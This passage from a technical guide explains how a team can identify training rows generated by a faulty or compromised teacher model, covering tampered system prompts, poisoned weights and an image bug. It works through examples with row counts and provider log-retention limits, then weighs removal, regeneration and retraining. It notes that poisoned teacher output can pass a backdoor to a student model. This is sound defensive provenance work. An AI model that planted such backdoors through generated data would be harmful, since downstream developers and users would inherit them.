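A notice may identify the faulty version by its endpoint name, snapshot, dates or configuration. If it gives only an alias, the team must work out which snapshot the provider means. In April 2026, OpenAI emailed customers a list of models it planned to retire, which a developer posted on OpenAI's forum as *Deprecation notice*. The list included `gpt-4-turbo` but not `gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09`, the snapshot behind it, so readers had to guess whether OpenAI would retire the snapshot too. It also gave an October shutdown date for `gpt-4-1106-preview`, which OpenAI had already shut down in March.

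OpenAI now lists `gpt-4-turbo` and its snapshot together. A wrong guess about a compromised snapshot could leave all the rows it generated in the training data, while a wrong guess about a retirement does little harm to a dataset because a retired OpenAI model stops returning responses.

If a notice gives a snapshot name, the team may still need to search for other names. For example, if `gpt-5.6-sol` proved faulty, the team would also need to search for its alias, `gpt-5.6`.

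### Sorting the rows

The search should cover every name that led to the faulty version, including redirects, fallbacks and names on other cloud services. Some pipelines store only their own labels, such as `generator` in Nvidia's Data Designer, so the team first has to find out which model each label pointed to during each run. Greco and colleagues explain that Data Designer looks up only the labels that a dataset's design refers to. A configuration file can therefore list a model that generated none of the rows.

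For each row *j*, let *P*ⱼ be the set of configurations that could have produced it, given everything in its record. Let *F* again be the set of configurations with the fault. The row is:

- **affected** if every configuration in *P*ⱼ is also in *F*
- **cleared** if none of them is in *F*
- **undecidable** if some are in *F* and some aren't.

A missing field makes *P*ⱼ larger, so it can never show that a row is unaffected. New evidence, such as a date from an old bill, can make *P*ⱼ smaller and show whether a previously undecidable row is affected.

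### An example with 180,000 rows

Suppose a team generated 1,000 rows a day through an alias for 180 days, starting on 1 January 2026. The alias pointed to snapshot B on days 60 to 119. On days 80 to 89, 4% of B's traffic went to servers where somebody had tampered with the system prompt. About 400 rows are bad, but the team may have to treat many more as suspect, depending on what it knows.

| What the team knows | Cleared | Undecidable | Affected | Sound rows lost if it removes every suspect row |
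|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias only | 0 | 180,000 | 0 | 179,600 |
| Row dates and the alias's history, or the returned snapshot name | 120,000 | 60,000 | 0 | 59,600 |
| Snapshot, timestamps and the dates of the tampering | 170,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 9,600 |
| A configuration digest for each response | 179,600 | 0 | 400 | 0 |

If B's weights had been poisoned instead, row dates and the alias's history would have been enough to identify the affected rows, which would be all 60,000 of B's and none of the other 120,000. Only a fault that affects part of a snapshot's traffic requires the more detailed records.

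The 4% figure is an average over all customers. If the router keeps each conversation on one server, as Anthropic's router tended to in 2025, a team that sent its requests in a few long conversations could have no bad rows or far more than 400.

**The cost of removing too many rows** is mostly the time spent checking their replacements. At one minute per row, a reviewer would need 3,000 hours for the whole dataset of 180,000 rows, 167 hours for 10,000 rows and about seven for 400. The API bill is smaller. At OpenAI's standard prices for GPT-6 Sol, a row with 500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 1.1 cents, so the team could replace all 180,000 rows for about $1,980 and 10,000 rows for $110.

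Removing the affected rows can also unbalance the dataset. If the team generated one subject at a time and reached chemistry in March, removing B's rows could remove all the chemistry examples.

A wrong date can leave bad rows in the dataset. Suppose the provider announces that the tampering began on day 83, when it really began on day 80. The team removes 7,000 rows but misses 120 of the 400 bad ones. Adding three days on each side of the announced dates would catch them all, but also remove another 6,000 rows. This margin is more valuable when the weights are poisoned, because each missed day then leaves 1,000 bad rows instead of about 40.

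If the provider never announced when the alias moved to B, the team might have to date the move from its weekly probes. Suppose the answers matched the previous snapshot on day 57 and B on day 64. Up to 7,000 rows generated between those tests could have come from either snapshot. The move away from B could leave another 7,000 in doubt.

Probes wouldn't help to date the tampering itself, because it affected only 4% of requests.

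### Asking the provider before its logs expire

With a request ID for each row, the team could send the provider the IDs of the 10,000 undecidable rows and ask which requests reached the tampered servers. The answer would identify the affected rows as precisely as a configuration digest would, but only if the provider logged the routing and still has the log.

Providers publish how long they keep prompts and answers. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a similar limit for its API, with much longer periods for flagged content. Anthropic has had a separate retention rule for its Mythos-class models since 9 June 2026. The figure for OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure comes from *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025), a Microsoft employee's answer on the company's support forum.

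| Service | How long it keeps prompts and answers | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API logs | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| Responses stored by OpenAI's Responses API | At least 30 days by default | Not stored if the customer turns storage off |
| OpenAI batch jobs and files | Until deleted | None for customers with zero data retention |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years if flagged as breaking its usage policy |
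| Anthropic's Mythos-class models | 30 days, on every platform that offers them | Not stated |
| Azure OpenAI (February 2025) | Up to 30 days | Not stored for customers approved for modified monitoring |

In the example, a 30-day limit means that logs from day 80 could be deleted by day 110 and logs from day 89 by day 119. If the notice appeared on day 115, about half of the logs from those days would already be gone. If it appeared after the run ended on day 180, none would be left. The team should send its request IDs to the provider on the day it reads the notice, before it has finished sorting the rows, and ask the provider to preserve the matching logs. OpenAI's exception for preventing harm might allow this, but OpenAI would decide.

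Customers with a zero data retention agreement depend especially heavily on their own records because providers keep less of their data. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic doesn't store their data after returning the response, except to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI excludes their prompts and answers from its monitoring logs and turns off response storage even if the customer enables it in a request.

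The published retention periods mainly cover the text of prompts and answers. A provider may keep routing details for a longer or shorter time than the text, or may have them but decline to search them for one customer. A team that buys a lot of data should ask the provider about both before it starts.

The team should also check what it can retrieve itself. Output files from old OpenAI batch jobs may still contain returned model names that the team's program discarded, so the team should save those files before anyone cleans up the account.

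### Removing, regenerating or retraining

Removing the suspect rows is the simplest choice when the team has plenty of data and those rows are spread evenly across subjects. In the example, removing 10,000 rows would shrink the dataset by less than 6%.

Inspecting the rows and keeping those that look sound is safe only for some faults. If a serving fault put stray characters into answers, the team can search for those characters. But poisoned weights or a tampered prompt can affect a student model through rows that look normal, so the team should remove the affected rows and any rows it can't determine to be affected or unaffected.

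Regenerating the suspect rows makes sense when they cover something the dataset needs. The team should first confirm that the endpoint no longer serves the faulty version, and each new row needs its own record.

The team also needs the original prompts, which may be stored only with the provider. OpenAI has let customers save prompts on its platform and refer to them by ID, but it plans to shut this feature down on 30 November 2026. A team whose records contain only those IDs should copy the prompt text before then.

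**Retraining** is a separate decision, because removing rows from a dataset doesn't change a student that has already learned from them. If the team saved checkpoints during training and knows the row order, it can restart from the last checkpoint before the first suspect row. But most training programs shuffle the data, so suspect rows usually appear early and the team has to start over.

If the teacher had a visible serving fault, the team might keep the current student and train the next one on clean data. If the teacher's weights were poisoned or its prompt was tampered with, the team should normally retrain the student, even if it passes its tests. The bad rows in the example make up only 0.2% of the dataset, but even a small share could pass on a backdoor.

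The team must also check whether other datasets include the affected rows and whether the student has generated training data for another model.

Some teams may be unable to retrain a student on the platform where they first trained it. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, and existing customers won't be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. A team that fine-tuned its student there and learned of a compromised teacher after that date would have to rebuild the student from a different base model.

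### The image bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna

On 25 September 2026, for example, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it had released on 22 September. It kept both names unchanged and lists no dated snapshot for either model, so only timestamps, not the returned model name, can separate rows generated before the fix from those generated after it.

The notice identifies the two models, the date of the fix and the kind of input. It doesn't give the hour of the fix, the date the bug began or the share of image requests affected. It is safest to assume the bug was present from the release and could have affected any image.

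Suppose a team generated 1,000 rows a day with GPT-6 Sol from 22 to 30 September, 300 of them from requests with images.

| Rows | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, all dates | 6,300 | Cleared |
| With images, 22–24 September | 900 | Treat as affected |
| With images, 25 September | 300 | Undecidable |
| With images, 26–30 September | 1,500 | Cleared |

If OpenAI's changelog follows Pacific time, the team should also treat image rows from between 00:00 and 07:00 UTC on 26 September as undecidable. Without timestamps, all 2,700 image rows would be suspect. If the team also couldn't tell which requests contained images, all 9,000 rows would be suspect.

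OpenAI specifically mentions computer use, in which the model works from screenshots. Its API has accepted images in tool call results since September 2025, so a search for images that checks only the user's messages would miss those in tool results.

For this fault, regenerating the rows is cheaper than investigating them. If each request used 1,500 input tokens and 300 output tokens, replacing the 900 affected rows and the 300 undecidable ones would cost about $7. The staff time needed to email OpenAI and ask at what hour the fix was made would cost more.

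### When the provider has retired the snapshot

After the provider retires the faulty snapshot, the team can still match its records to a notice, but it can't send the snapshot new questions or regenerate rows with a sound configuration of it. Any comparison has to rely on answers that someone has already saved. OpenAI plans to shut down its older GPT-5 and o3 snapshots on 11 December 2026 and recommends GPT-5.6 models instead, but rows regenerated with those models would come from different teachers. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model.

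OpenAI can shorten its usual notice periods for safety reasons, so a compromised snapshot could disappear with little warning. The team may not have time to collect probe answers after a notice appears, which is another reason to collect them during the run.

If the teacher was an open model, other hosts may still serve it. Parikh replaced each named model's stored profile with eight answers per question from other hosts of the same model, and the four endpoints that had failed his test still failed. A team could build a reference the same way after its original host closes, though this would identify only the model and wouldn't detect a tampered prompt that only the old host used.

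### What a useful notice would contain

A provider could spare its customers most of this work with a short, structured notice. For the example with 180,000 rows, it might look like this, with invented names and times:

```
fault:          altered system prompt on some servers
names:          example-latest, example-2026-03-01
services:       provider's own API; not other clouds
start_utc:      2026-03-21T00:00Z
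end_utc:        2026-03-31T00:00Z
share:          4% of requests, clustered by conversation
requests:       all types of input
configuration:  sha256:20d5...
not_affected:   weights; all other snapshots
lookup:         send request IDs by 2026-06-30
logs:           preserved until 2026-12-31
revised:        2026-04-09 (first version 2026-04-07)
```

The start time matters most, and often only the provider knows it. The affected period should include any test on a small group of users before the full release and the hours when a fix was rolling out. If the provider is unsure when the problem started, it should give the earliest possible time so that customers don't treat affected rows as safe.

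The notice should list every alias and cloud service, including those the fault didn't affect. OpenAI's image notice covers its API and its programming tool, Codex, but doesn't mention Amazon Bedrock, where OpenAI also sells some of its models. Customers can't tell whether an omitted service is safe or the provider forgot to list it.

Knowing which region had a fault helps customers only if they can match that region to their rows. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) points out that customers who use Vertex AI's global endpoint can't control which region processes a request. If a fault affected only one region, they would need Google to look up their requests. The paper proposes "route receipts", which record how the provider routed a request. Amazon already returns part of this information when Bedrock's prompt router chooses a model, because the response identifies that model.

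The lookup would be the most valuable part of the notice for customers. A provider that doesn't want to publish details of its servers could accept a list of request IDs and answer "affected", "not affected" or "unknown" for each. It would have to preserve the relevant logs as soon as it discovered the fault, since it might otherwise delete them under a 30-day retention limit before finishing its investigation.
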